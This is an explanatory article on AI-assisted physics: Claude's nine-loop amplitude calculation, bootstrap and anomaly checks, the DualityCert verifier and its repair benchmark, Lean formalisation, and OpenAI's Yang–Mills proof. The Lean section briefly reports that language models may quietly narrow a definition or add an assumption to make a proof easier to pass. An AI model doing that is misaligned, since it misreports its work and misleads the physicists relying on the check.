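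### Two routes to the same coefficients

Claude did the calculation twice, once by bootstrapping the six-particle amplitude directly and once by starting from a form factor. This form factor is similar to an amplitude, but describes how a single source produces three particles. A relation called antipodal duality connects it to the six-particle amplitude. Roughly, reading the form factor's strings backwards and translating the letters gives the amplitude for a restricted set of momenta. Dixon's team had used the same relation to reach eight loops.

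ITHome's *Anthropic Claude 刷新物理学世界纪录*, an article on a Chinese technology site, describes the scale of the second route. The established approach led to 1.85 million unknown coefficients, too many for the computer's memory. Claude cut the unknowns to 76,000 by using antipodal duality to guess part of the answer in advance and by applying further symmetries. It solved the equations exactly, in whole numbers, and repeated the work using remainders after division by several large primes. One solution remained. Written as an amplitude for the restricted momenta, it had more than 30 billion terms, compared with 1.67 billion at eight loops.

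Zhang reports that the two routes agreed on all of more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients. This is strong evidence against a coding error, because a sign error in one program, for example, would go unnoticed only if the other program, which solves different equations, had an equivalent error. The agreement also supports antipodal duality, which the direct route doesn't rely on. But the routes weren't fully independent, because the same model wrote both programs, working from the same group's papers, and both assume that strings in the expected letters can express the answer. If that assumption had failed at nine loops, the equations would most likely have had no solution, as in the example with x = ½.

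### The bill and the referee

At retail prices, each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000, according to both Chinese reports. 4gravitons puts the figure at "$1,000 or so" and adds that at least 90 per cent of the computing cost went on the language model. Running the direct route's Python code, a computation that was supposed to be out of reach, cost only about $100, which ITHome equates to renting 96 processors for a week. Most of the money went on turning published methods into correct code, work that a salaried physicist would otherwise have done.

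The Anthropic team sent the result to Dixon on 1 September. He already had tools for testing candidate answers, and he confirmed the result after two weeks of checking. Planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills has unusually many such tests. For example, Benjamin Basso, Amit Sever and Pedro Vieira showed in 2013 how to calculate the amplitude's behaviour near the limit of parallel gluons by a separate method that doesn't work loop by loop. The files are now in Zenodo, a public repository. Zhang says other physicists have yet to digest the details of the method and check them independently.

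Von Hippel remarks on 4gravitons that Anthropic happened to choose a challenge that was "particularly easy to verify". He told the company to contact the scientists involved before trying any of his other problems, partly to make sure it understood the problem and had a plan for verifying the answer. Even this easy case took Dixon, the physicist who knew the calculation best, two weeks to check, after a run that lasted days. Dixon could rely on methods he and his collaborators had spent more than a decade developing. For a less well-studied problem, no one would have been as well prepared to check a surprising answer.

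Song He's team at the Institute of Theoretical Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also reached most of the result at about the same time, and put its core data for two to nine loops on Zenodo on 17 September. According to ITHome, GPT-6 helped the team calculate some of the constraints, but people designed the overall approach. The team's data makes the result more secure, because Claude's data can now be compared with data from different people using a different model. The team's work also makes Claude's achievement look less exceptional, since people with modest AI help were about to reach the result anyway.

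Von Hippel describes the method as a clear recipe that physicists had refined over several papers, though not an easy one to follow. He thinks the episode shows a lot about what a theorist with a spare $1,000 can now do, but little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs. *Some HEP-TH News* likewise finds no new method in Claude's work and no practical application for the nine-loop amplitude. Theorists want such results mainly as clues to a different formulation of the theory.

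### Learning to predict the coefficients

Dixon had already used AI on this problem. In *Transforming the Bootstrap* (2024), he, Tianji Cai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on coefficients from finished calculations of the three-particle form factor. In one experiment, the network predicted a coefficient from its string of letters. In another, it predicted the coefficient using only those of related strings from one loop lower, which the researchers produced by striking out letters. The networks were right more than 98 per cent of the time on both tasks.

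A finished amplitude that is 98 per cent accurate would be useless, because one wrong coefficient spoils the answer. The same accuracy can still be valuable for guessing, because bad guesses fail the linear equations and good ones remove unknowns. According to ITHome, Dixon's group intended to use its networks this way to reach higher loops, because its tools could verify any candidate a machine produced. Kyle Cranmer, one of Dixon's collaborators on the project, wrote that Anthropic had scooped them. A general-purpose model had overtaken the small specialised networks by carrying out the full calculation.

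The coefficients also contain patterns that people can read. In an eight-loop calculation of a different form factor, Dixon and Li report sequences of coefficients that appear to follow fixed rules at every loop order. Each new loop order is a serious test of such a rule, because attractive conjectures in this field often turn out to be false. According to 4gravitons, the mathematician Lauren Williams went through a series of conjectures about a related geometrical object at the field's 2026 conference, and mathematicians or physicists had found counterexamples to most of them in the last few years.

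The method is harder to apply to quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the actual theory of the strong force, which has less symmetry and messier functions. *Bootstrapping two-loop six-gluon amplitudes in QCD* (2026) takes it as far as two loops. Von Hippel wrote about a conference talk on the QCD bootstrap that, as he understood it, the method still captured only the most complicated class of functions in each amplitude and had found no new amplitudes.

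### Ruling a theory out

The conformal bootstrap applies constraints to whole theories. It grew out of the study of critical points, such as the temperature at which a heated magnet loses its magnetism. The usual model of a magnet is the Ising model, a grid of arrows that each point up or down and tend to point the same way as their neighbours. At the critical temperature, patches of aligned arrows appear at every size, so the pattern looks statistically the same under magnification. A theory with this property usually has a larger symmetry, called conformal symmetry, which also allows the amount of magnification to vary from place to place.

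Each measurable quantity in such a theory has a scaling dimension, a number that determines how quickly the correlation between its values at two points falls as the points move apart. For the arrows of the three-dimensional Ising model, which nobody has solved exactly, the scaling dimension is about 0.518. Doubling the distance between two arrows therefore divides their correlation by 2 to the power 2 × 0.518, or about 2.05.

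The main constraint is crossing symmetry, which requires two ways of calculating the correlation between values at four points to agree. A physicist can pair point 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, or pair 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Each calculation adds up contributions from all the quantities in the theory, and each contribution is a known function multiplied by an unknown number. In theories where probabilities are never negative and add up to 1, that number is the square of a real number, so it can't be negative.

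This positivity makes it possible to exclude a theory without solving it. Suppose that crossing symmetry gave just two equations, with unknown squares p and q:

1 + 2p − 3q = 0

1 − p + 2q = 0

Twice the first equation plus three times the second gives 5 + p = 0, which is impossible because p can't be negative, so no theory satisfies both equations. The multipliers 2 and 3 are a certificate of this. Finding them may have taken a search, but a reader can confirm the conclusion with a few additions. The contradiction depends on positivity, since p = −5 and q = −3 solve both equations.

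In *Bounding scalar operator dimensions in 4D CFT* (2008), Riccardo Rattazzi, Slava Rychkov and colleagues turned this argument into a practical method. A physicist assumes some scaling dimensions, and a computer searches for multipliers that make every possible contribution zero or positive, with at least one definitely positive. If it finds them, no theory has those dimensions. Checking the multipliers takes more than a few additions, because a real theory has infinitely many quantities and the contribution has to be non-negative for all the scaling dimensions they might have. But checking them only requires evaluating given functions, while the search has to explore an enormous space of multipliers. Physicists usually rely on high-precision arithmetic for the check. A mathematical proof would also need rigorous bounds on the rounding errors and on the terms the program leaves out.

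If the search fails, the theory may exist, or the computer may have used too few equations to rule it out, so this method can't certify that a theory is allowed.

Such a certificate can be hard to find, as a famous example from mathematics shows. In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed that a function with certain positivity properties would prove a limit on how densely spheres can fill space. In eight dimensions, the right function would prove that a known arrangement was the densest possible. The properties it needed were known, but nobody could write it down until Maryna Viazovska did in 2016. Thomas Hartman, Dalimil Mazáč and Leonardo Rastelli showed in *Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* (2019) that the Cohn–Elkies method is the same as a version of the conformal bootstrap.

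### The three-dimensional Ising model

For the Ising model, the exclusions leave only a tiny region that physicists call an island. The method works with two scaling dimensions, one for the arrows and one for the local energy, which depends on whether neighbouring arrows agree. In 2016 Filip Kos, David Poland and colleagues, in *Precision Islands in the Ising and O(N) Models*, excluded everything outside a small region around 0.5181489 and 1.412625. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising stress tensor* (2024), by Cyuan-Han Chang and colleagues, added constraints from the quantity that describes energy and momentum, and narrowed the ranges to:

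- 0.518148806 ± 0.000000024 for the arrows;
- 1.41262528 ± 0.00000029 for the local energy.

These ranges are more than thirty times narrower than those of 2016. If its assumptions hold, the bootstrap excludes every value outside its range, to within the accuracy of the numerical work, whereas the error bars on a simulation give a likely range. Martin Hasenbusch's 2021 simulations imply 0.518142 ± 0.000020 for the arrows, which agrees with the bootstrap but is several hundred times less precise.

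### Searching the allowed region

Machine learning has mostly helped find theories that might be allowed. In *Conformal bootstrap with reinforcement learning* (2022), Gergely Kántor, Vasilis Niarchos and Constantinos Papageorgakis had a program propose scaling dimensions and coefficients and rewarded it for bringing a shortened version of the crossing equations closer to balance. On two-dimensional theories that physicists had already solved, it found good approximations to the answers. But a small imbalance only suggests a real theory, because the program drops most of the infinite sum and numbers can nearly satisfy the shortened equations without belonging to any real theory. A failed search doesn't exclude a theory either.

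The S-matrix bootstrap applies similar reasoning to the scattering of particles. It requires the probabilities of all outcomes to add up to one, and amplitudes to depend on energy in the way that causality is thought to require. Aurélien Dersy, Matthew Schwartz and Alexander Zhiboedov, in *Reconstructing S-matrix Phases with Machine Learning* (2023), used a neural network on one part of this problem. Experiments measure the size of an amplitude but not its phase (its angle as a complex number), and the rule about probabilities links the two. Given a size, the network searched for a phase that satisfied the rule. It could usually find one if one existed, and a large remaining error was a fairly good sign that none did. The network also found new examples where two different phases fit the same size. Anyone can check how well both phases satisfy the rule by substituting them into its equation.

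Finding the limits of the allowed region can take far more computing than calculating the nine-loop amplitude did. According to 4gravitons' report from the 2026 conference, Piotr Tourkine described an S-matrix calculation in higher dimensions that used 100,000 processor-hours. Claude's direct route used about 16,000 processor-hours, running on 96 processors for a week.

Physicists can rule out some theories without a supercomputer. Under standard assumptions, when two particles scatter at low energy without changing direction, one coefficient in the amplitude equals a sum of collision probabilities at all energies. Probabilities can't be negative, so any proposed theory with a negative value for this coefficient is inconsistent with those assumptions. Physicists have used such arguments against some modified theories of gravity, including ones in which the graviton has mass. Massless particles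 in loops caused problems for the original arguments, but newer methods allow for them.

### What the constraints assume

An exclusion is only as reliable as its assumptions. Physicists obtain the Ising island by assuming that the theory is unchanged when every arrow flips, and that exactly two of its quantities have scaling dimensions below 3. Each of these two quantities corresponds to something an experimenter has to adjust to reach the critical point. For a magnet, these are the temperature and the applied magnetic field. Water also requires two adjustments, to temperature and pressure, and it shares the Ising model's scaling dimensions. A physicist who applies the bootstrap's numbers to water therefore relies on observations of water as well as on mathematics. The calculation would not apply to a material that needed a third adjustment.

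Liquid helium shows how this can become a practical problem. When cooled to about two degrees above absolute zero, it becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction. Physicists expect this transition to belong to the same class as a model called O(2), in which the arrows can point anywhere in a plane. A 1992 experiment on the Space Shuttle measured the transition in near-weightlessness, because gravity blurs it on Earth. The final analysis gave 0.6709 ± 0.0001 for a number that describes how the range of correlations in the helium grows near the transition. *Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents* (2019), by Shai Chester and colleagues, used the conformal bootstrap to obtain 0.67175 ± 0.00010 for the O(2) model, which agrees with simulations but clearly conflicts with the shuttle result.

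The agreement with simulations makes an error in the bootstrap unlikely. The shuttle analysis may contain an undetected error, or helium may differ from the O(2) model in a way that matters. More bootstrap calculations would determine the O(2) model's value more precisely, but they wouldn't show which explanation is right, because none of the constraints is specific to helium.

Even correct assumptions usually allow many theories. Current constraints permit many different worlds, though some physicists hope that consistency will eventually single out string theory. Planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills has passed every consistency test physicists have tried, through nine loops for six particles, but it predicts that every gluon has massless partners of lower spin, and physicists have never observed one.

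## What do symmetry and anomaly checks prove?

Physicists can do some consistency tests with only a list of particles, their charges and school arithmetic. They use these tests to look for anomalies, which occur when quantum corrections break a symmetry of the classical equations.

How much an anomaly matters depends on the symmetry it breaks. A global symmetry acts the same way at every point in space and time, and a theory can be consistent without it. For instance, physicists could not explain how fast the neutral pion, a short-lived particle related to the proton, decays into two photons until they discovered the anomaly responsible in 1969.

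An anomaly in a gauge symmetry is much more serious. The field that describes light has four components at each point, but light has only two polarisations. Gauge symmetry stops the extra components from affecting any measurement. If quantum corrections break the symmetry, the extra components start to affect measurements, and the probabilities of all possible outcomes may no longer add up to one. According to *A Pedagogical Introduction to Anomalies in Quantum Field Theory* (Çubukçu and Bilal, 2026), the theory may also stop obeying special relativity or produce infinities that physicists can't remove in the usual way.

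An anomaly check takes little effort because anomalies come entirely from one-loop diagrams. Each matter particle adds a contribution, with opposite signs for left-handed particles (roughly, those that spin against their direction of motion) and right-handed ones. A theory passes the check if the contributions cancel.

### Adding up the charges

The matter particles of the Standard Model come in three generations, which have the same charges but different masses. The lightest generation contains the up and down quarks, the electron and a neutrino. Each particle has a hypercharge, Y, which is related to its electric charge. The weak force acts only on left-handed particles, which it groups in pairs. The upper member has electric charge Y + ½ and the lower has Y − ½. For right-handed particles, Y is the electric charge. Each quark comes in three versions, called colours, which are the charges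 of the strong force.

| Particles | Number | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Left-handed up and down quarks | 6 | 1/6 |
| Left-handed neutrino and electron | 2 | −1/2 |
| Right-handed up quarks | 3 | 2/3 |
| Right-handed down quarks | 3 | −1/3 |
| Right-handed electron | 1 | −1 |

Four sums have to be zero, with left-handed particles counted positively and right-handed ones negatively:

| Sum | Arithmetic | Total |
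|---|---|---|
| Y | 6(1/6) + 2(−1/2) − 3(2/3) − 3(−1/3) − (−1) | 0 |
| Y³ | 1/36 − 1/4 − 8/9 + 1/9 + 1 | 0 |
| Y of the weak pairs | 3(1/6) + (−1/2) | 0 |
| Y of the quarks, for one colour | 2(1/6) − 2/3 − (−1/3) | 0 |

The sum of Y must be zero for the theory to be consistent with gravity, and the sum of Y³ must be zero for hypercharge to be consistent by itself. The other two sums check hypercharge in combination with the weak force and with the strong force. In 1982, Edward Witten discovered a separate rule that the number of weak pairs must be even. There are four, one for each of the three quark colours and one for the neutrino and electron.

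If the right-handed electron had a hypercharge of −2 instead of −1, the sum of Y would be 1 and the sum of Y³ would be 7, so the theory would be inconsistent. The two mixed sums would still be zero, because the right-handed electron is not affected by the weak force or the strong force. Changing any single hypercharge in the table makes the sum of Y nonzero.

However, changing several hypercharges at once can keep all four sums at zero, as doubling every hypercharge does. *Hypercharge Quantisation and Fermat's Last Theorem* (Lohitsiri and Tong, 2019) explains that only two sets of hypercharges pass, apart from those obtained by such rescaling or by swapping the two right-handed quarks. One is the real set. In the other, only the right-handed quarks have hypercharge, in equal and opposite amounts, which is nothing like the world we observe.

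They also show that if all hypercharges are whole-number multiples of some unit, the sum of Y is zero whenever the other three are. The proof turns the conditions into the equation x³ + y³ = z³, the simplest case of Fermat's Last Theorem. So the sum of Y isn't an additional test for anyone who already assumes such a unit.

The sums also explain why a hydrogen atom is neutral. A proton contains two up quarks and a down quark, so its electric charge is ½ plus three times the hypercharge of the left-handed quarks. The electron's charge is the hypercharge of the left-handed electron and neutrino pair minus ½. These two charges are equal and opposite because the weak sum must be zero.

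The Standard Model's success in the anomaly check is impressive partly because nobody designed the theory to pass it. *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) notes that physicists only discovered anomalies around 1969, late in the theory's development, so cancelling them was not one of its original assumptions. After physicists discovered the bottom quark in 1977, the need to cancel anomalies also gave them one reason to expect a partner for it, the top quark, which they found in 1995.

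### A neutrino that makes no difference

The table above has no right-handed neutrino. Physicists have never detected one, but many expect it to exist because it would give neutrinos mass in the same way as other particles. It would have zero hypercharge and wouldn't feel the weak or strong force, so it would add nothing to the sums of Y and Y³ and wouldn't appear in the mixed sums. Every sum would still be zero, even with a hundred such neutrinos. *The Minimal Dimensionless Standard Model (MDSM) and its Cosmology* (2011) says that physicists added the particle to explain observations of neutrinos changing type, and had no independent theoretical reason for it.

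The sums also don't determine the number of generations, because the charges cancel within each one. A theory called SU(5), which would unify the three forces, passes these checks too, although experiments have ruled out its simplest version.

The neutrino would matter if nature had another force, acting on a charge called B − L. This charge is 1/3 for each quark and −1 for each electron or neutrino. Without a right-handed neutrino, its sum is:

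6(1/3) + 2(−1) − 3(1/3) − 3(1/3) − (−1) = −1

A right-handed neutrino would contribute −(−1) = 1 and bring the sum to zero. Such a force would therefore require the particle, but the arithmetic gives no reason to think the force exists, and it doesn't single out B − L. Ma's *Symmetries of the Standard Model without and with a Right-Handed Neutrino* proposes a force that acts on a different combination of charges and would need just one right-handed neutrino for all three generations.

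### Two theories with the same low-energy physics

Anomalies in global symmetries are harmless, but they are useful for testing claims about strongly interacting theories. Physicists describe the strong force in terms of quarks at high energies and in terms of protons, pions and other composites at low energies. Working out how quarks form these composites is very hard, but Gerard 't Hooft showed around 1980 that some anomalies must be the same whether physicists calculate them from the quarks or from the composites.

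His argument starts by imagining that a global symmetry is a gauge symmetry with an extremely weak force. Its anomaly would then make the theory inconsistent, so he adds hypothetical particles that feel only this new force and cancel the anomaly. The combined theory is consistent, so it must remain consistent at low energies. The extra particles contribute the same amount to the anomaly at low energies as before, so whatever the quarks have turned into must contribute the same amount as the quarks did.

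This test, called anomaly matching, is some of the best evidence for Seiberg duality, which Nathan Seiberg proposed in 1994. It claims that two supersymmetric theories with different particles and different forces have the same low-energy physics. For example, one theory has three colours and five types of quark. Its partner has two colours, five types of quark and 25 extra particles with no colour. Supersymmetric theories of this sort have a global symmetry whose charge is called R-charge, and gluinos are the supersymmetric partners of gluons. The charges are:

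| | Three colours | Two colours |
|---|---|---|
| Gluinos | 8 with charge 1 | 3 with charge 1 |
| Quarks and antiquarks | 30 with charge −3/5 | 20 with charge −2/5 |
| Colourless particles | none | 25 with charge −1/5 |
| Sum of charges | 8 − 18 = −10 | 3 − 8 − 5 = −10 |
| Sum of cubes | 8 − 6.48 = 1.52 | 3 − 1.28 − 0.2 = 1.52 |

Both sums agree even though the theories have different numbers of particles. The sums also agree in other cases. A theory with N colours and F types of quark pairs with one that has F − N colours.

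Nobody has fully proved Seiberg duality. One theory can interact weakly where the other interacts strongly, so an easy calculation can replace a hard one, but this also makes the duality hard to test directly. Yu lists the original evidence in *DualityCert*. Besides the anomalies, it included matching lists of composite particles, matching sets of lowest-energy states, and consistent behaviour when some quarks become heavy. Giving one type of quark a large mass removes it from the low-energy physics of the first theory. In the partner theory, the same change removes one type of quark and one colour, which leaves the pair of theories that Seiberg's rule predicts.

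### Matching by coincidence

Anomalies can also match when the proposed physics is wrong. *Misleading Anomaly Matchings?* (Brodie, Cho and Intriligator, 1998) examines a family of supersymmetric theories, one for each whole number N from 5 upwards. The simplest guess about their low-energy physics is that everything combines into N − 1 composite particles that hardly interact.

For N = 6, the original theory has 15 gluinos with R-charge 1 and 20 matter particles with R-charge −½. Their charges add up to 15 − 10 = 5, and the cubes of their charges add up to 15 − 2.5 = 12.5. The five proposed composites have charges 0, ½, 1, 3/2 and 2, which also add up to 5, and their cubes add up to 12.5. Another test, based on a different kind of symmetry, gives 20 for both the original theory and the composites.

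Brodie and colleagues nevertheless argue that the guess is wrong. In some states of the theory the gluons remain massless, and these states come arbitrarily close to the one where the composites are supposed to be the only massless particles. It is hard to see how the gluons could suddenly disappear from the list of massless particles in that one state. The guess also fails when the matter particles are given a large mass. With N = 6, the remaining theory is known to have four lowest-energy states that preserve supersymmetry. If the composites were the only massless particles before the mass was added, adding it would break supersymmetry and no such states would exist.

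The coincidence has a mathematical explanation. Another family of theories does form simple composites, so its anomalies have to match. Replacing 2N with −N in that family's formulas gives the formulas for this one, so the anomalies match here too, even though this family doesn't form simple composites. The same algebra guarantees a match for N = 7, N = 8 and so on, so checking those cases adds no evidence for the guess.

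Brodie and colleagues call this a rare example, but it mattered in practice because other physicists had proposed a mechanism for supersymmetry breaking that relied on a similar match in a smaller theory. In 1998, physicists had not yet settled whether that match was also a coincidence.

### DualityCert's checks

Yu's DualityCert, released in July 2026, automates many of the tests for Seiberg duality. It works on theories in the form of networks, in which each node is a force and each arrow is a set of matter particles. Its checks fall into four families:

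- gauge anomalies must cancel within each theory, and global anomalies must match between the two;
- every interaction term must respect the gauge symmetries and have a total R-charge of 2;
- the central charge, a number that roughly measures how much a theory contains, must be the same for both;
- lists of simple composites, up to a certain size, must agree.

These checks overlap. DualityCert computes the central charge from the sum of the R-charges and the sum of their cubes, so if both sums match, the central charges match automatically. Comparing composites provides new information, but a true duality could fail this check because the size of a composite isn't always the same in both theories. Yu describes the comparison as a proxy, not a strict necessary condition.

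Of the 23 items on the full list, DualityCert returns a verdict on 11 for a typical good pair and records the other 12 without one. One of those 12 is the test with heavy particles, which DualityCert doesn't yet implement. This is a serious gap, because that kind of test gave one of the strongest arguments against the misleading match. DualityCert also doesn't apply Witten's rule about even numbers, and it takes the R-charges from the user instead of calculating the correct ones.

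### Repairing broken claims

Yu used DualityCert to test whether language models could repair false claims. He began with pairs of theories from string theory that passed every check DualityCert judged, and made one change to the second theory in each pair. Of the 145 broken claims this produced, 38 had lost an interaction term, 13 had an interaction with the wrong sign, 52 had a wrong R-charge and 42 had the wrong number of colours at one node. A model saw both theories and had to return a corrected version of the second. It was not allowed to return an exact copy of the first theory, which would have passed every matching test.

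The main experiment used DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen-Plus, and Yu later added MiniMax-M2.5. Each model went through all the claims three times with each method. The percentages below are averages over the three runs, and the last row follows from the differences that Yu reports:

| Method | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen-Plus | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 8% | 7% | 12% |
| Up to 5 attempts, told only that the last one failed | 17% | 14% | 23% |
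| Up to 5 attempts, told which checks failed | 15% | 23% | 26% |
| Up to 11 separate attempts, stopping at the first pass | 42% | 17% | 54% |
| The first three methods in turn, up to 11 attempts | 32% | 32% | 45% |

All three models did better with the verifier than with a single unaided attempt. DeepSeek-Chat and MiniMax-M2.5 did best when they made many fresh guesses and DualityCert rejected the bad ones. Qwen-Plus gained more from feedback on which checks had failed. When Yu replaced the names of the checks with meaningless labels, Qwen-Plus's success rate dropped by 6.4 percentage points, while the other two models showed no clear change.

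Many failures had little to do with physics. When the models received the names of the failed checks, 32 to 45 per cent of their final outcomes were invalid, for example because the reply wasn't in a usable format. The models failed on almost all of the harder problems. In smaller trials on 120 claims with two changes instead of one, DeepSeek-Chat never repaired more than 7 per cent. None of the three models was among the strongest available in mid-2026, so newer ones might do much better.

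### What a certificate is worth

In this experiment, a repair counted as a success if DualityCert accepted it. Nobody independently established that the repaired theories were dual, so the experiment couldn't measure how often DualityCert accepts a false claim, and Yu gives no such rate.

Yu's selection of claims for the benchmark could also hide errors by DualityCert. He kept a broken claim only if DualityCert rejected it, and discarded 52 candidates when it didn't give the expected verdict. Some of these may have been false claims that DualityCert accepted. Others may not have been false, since redefining a field can sometimes undo a changed sign. The 145 remaining claims contain only mistakes that DualityCert can detect, so its perfect record of rejecting them isn't evidence that it would detect other mistakes.

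A rejection is usually stronger evidence than a pass, but the mistake behind it may be small. In 52 of the broken claims, the only error was one R-charge, so a physicist who abandoned the whole idea after a rejection would have discarded a good duality over a clerical error.

How strongly a pass supports a claim depends on where the claim came from. Seiberg's rule gives matching anomalies for many different numbers of colours and quarks, without anyone adjusting the charges case by case. If a language model changes a theory until it passes, the same certificate is weaker evidence, because the theory was selected partly for passing. DualityCert can still save physicists a lot of work by discarding pairs with mismatched anomalies, which would leave far fewer candidates for the heavy-particle test and other checks that take more thought.

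## Can physics be put into a proof checker?

DualityCert can show that two theories agree on everything it tested, but only a proof could establish that they agree on everything. Lean could check such a proof, but someone would have to write it, and to do that they would first have to define both theories exactly. Nobody has done this for most of the theories that particle physicists use.

### Definitions and approximations

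Physicists usually specify a quantum field theory by writing down a formula, called the action, and averaging over every possible arrangement of the fields. The action determines how much each arrangement counts. When the fields interact, mathematicians don't in general know how to define this average in four dimensions, and calculating it in the straightforward way gives infinite answers. Physicists have methods for removing the infinities, and the results can be extremely accurate. For example, the calculated and measured strengths of the electron's magnetism agree to about one part in a trillion. But these methods give the answer as a series of corrections, and most physicists think that the corrections would eventually start growing, so that the full series has no sum. Physicists stop after the first few terms because those terms match experiments.

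A pendulum is a simpler example of the same habit. The force on it depends on the sine of its angle θ, and textbooks replace sin θ with θ when the swing is small. The equation sin θ = θ is false for every angle except zero, so nobody can prove it in Lean. A physicist can prove that, for positive θ, the two differ by at most θ³/6. At θ = 0.1 (about six degrees), the error is less than 0.2 per cent. For most calculations in quantum field theory, physicists have no such limit on the error.

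Lean also lets a user declare a new axiom without proving it. For example, a user could declare that sin θ = θ for all angles. Setting θ equal to π would then give 0 = π, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. For this reason, Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, advise against adding axioms and recommend writing physical assumptions as conditions of the theorem. The theorem then establishes only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and a reader who doubts one of them can see what depends on it.

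Even a well-understood subject can have several competing definitions. Physicists can describe electromagnetism with fields or with potentials, and they can treat either as smooth functions or as more general mathematical objects. A theorem about one description doesn't apply to another until someone proves the connection. Physics papers also tend to mix definitions, assumptions and interpretation, so whoever formalises a paper has to work out what it claims. Krippendorf and colleagues think this is often the hardest part of formalising physics.

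Putting physics into a proof checker turns up mistakes. A widely cited 2006 paper gave a condition for the stability of a theory with two sets of Higgs fields, where the Standard Model has one. The condition missed some edge cases.

### Building a library of physics

Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, contained 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems from 772 contributors on 24 September 2026. Physlib, which aims to be the equivalent library for physics, is far smaller. Its developers merged two earlier projects to form it. It covers basic electromagnetism and parts of string theory, quantum field theory and quantum information. Contributors can start from whatever equations suit their subject and prove the connections between subjects later.

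Krippendorf and colleagues illustrate the method with a moving particle. They define a particle as a mass and a velocity, require the mass to be positive, define the kinetic energy as ½mv², and prove that it is never negative. Lean would accept the same theorem if someone had forgotten the ½, because mv² is never negative either. Trying to prove a second theorem, that the kinetic energy of a particle pushed from rest equals the work done on it, could expose the mistake. A constant force F acting over a distance d does work Fd and leaves the particle with v² = 2Fd/m. The correct definition then gives a kinetic energy of Fd, but the faulty one gives 2Fd.

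Krippendorf and colleagues recommend two safeguards. The first is to surround each definition with theorems that would fail if the definition were wrong, and the second is review by someone other than the author. Neither works automatically. For example, a user could define kinetic energy as the work done on the particle and then "prove" that the two are equal, which would be true only by definition. Krippendorf and colleagues describe this as a common failing.

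Putting a single line of a paper into Lean could once take a day. Language models now do much of this work well, because they can immediately check in Lean whether a proof succeeds. They are less reliable at choosing definitions. A model may define only a special case of the intended object, or add an assumption that makes the proof easier, and no program can detect this with certainty. Users also feel less need to read code that compiles, so the checking falls to the people who maintain the libraries. Physlib, unlike Mathlib, has no organisation that hires reviewers.

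Krippendorf and colleagues want physicists to use formal libraries to verify results and make them reusable. Their most ambitious aim is to prove statements about whole classes of theories. A small example is Lohitsiri and Tong's result that only two kinds of hypercharge assignment pass the anomaly checks, which no one could have proved by trying assignments one at a time. Larger targets include proving which low-energy effects string theory must have under stated assumptions, and classifying every explanation of dark matter within a given framework.

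In *Some Notes on AI*, Peter Woit writes that formalisation is generally not relevant to fundamental theoretical physics, except perhaps in areas close to mathematics. He thinks the subject has long been stuck and that much of its research consists of increasingly irrelevant calculations. Putting those calculations into Lean would make them more reliable but no more relevant. Krippendorf and colleagues expect the first benefits in fields with long or disputed derivations, such as quantum field theory and quantum information.

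Lean probably won't help much in finding the next theory of nature, as Woit argues. But AI systems can already produce derivations faster than experts can read them, and somebody has to find the wrong ones even if the subject isn't advancing. The largest test so far was in the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, an area that Woit exempts.

### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

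One way to avoid the infinities is to replace continuous spacetime with a grid of points in a box. The average over all arrangements of the fields then involves a finite number of variables, so it is an ordinary, well-defined integral. To recover the real theory, the grid spacing has to shrink to zero and the box has to grow without limit. A proof that the theory exists has to show that the grid version converges to a sensible limit as this happens.

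The official statement of the Clay Institute's prize problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, requires a sensible theory to satisfy a recognised list of axioms, including agreement with special relativity. The theory must also reproduce the predictions of physicists' usual approximate calculations at short distances. The problem concerns "pure" Yang–Mills theory, which has gluons or similar particles but no quarks.

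The prize also requires a proof that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. Electromagnetism has no mass gap because photons are massless. Physicists expect the gluons in pure Yang–Mills theory to bind into particles with mass. Computer simulations support this, but nobody has proved it.

In the 1980s, Tadeusz Balaban made the most progress on proving existence. He grouped neighbouring grid points into blocks, averaged over the details inside each block to get a coarser grid, and repeated the process many times. He aimed to show that the important quantities stay within fixed limits however fine the original grid was. Witten told The Economist (republished in Mint as *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*) that the programme was very complicated but faced no obvious insurmountable obstacles. He thought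 that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

### The announcement and the committee

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence of several quantum field theories in four dimensions. These include pure Yang–Mills theory and quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and gluons, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI also claimed "a unified completion of the Standard Model". OpenAI said its models had written the Yang–Mills proof by 9 September and the QCD proof by 18 September, but it had waited for the Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof, which was ready on 16 October.

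The written account ran to 1,147 pages, and none of it was public at first. OpenAI published its new results in mathematics and computer science the same day, but Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company left the release of the physics material to a committee of outside experts. David Gross of the University of California, Santa Barbara, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, chaired the committee. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, gives the other members as Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton, and Nikita Nekrasov of the Simons Center for Geometry and Physics. The committee members were unpaid and free to publish their conclusions.

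The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Many mathematicians objected to the secrecy. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London three days after the announcement, they complained that AI companies were flooding their field with nearly unreadable papers and hiding other results, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

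On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the code corresponded to the written proof. A week later they said they were satisfied about pure Yang–Mills theory and published the code, about a million lines. They still held back the written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint.

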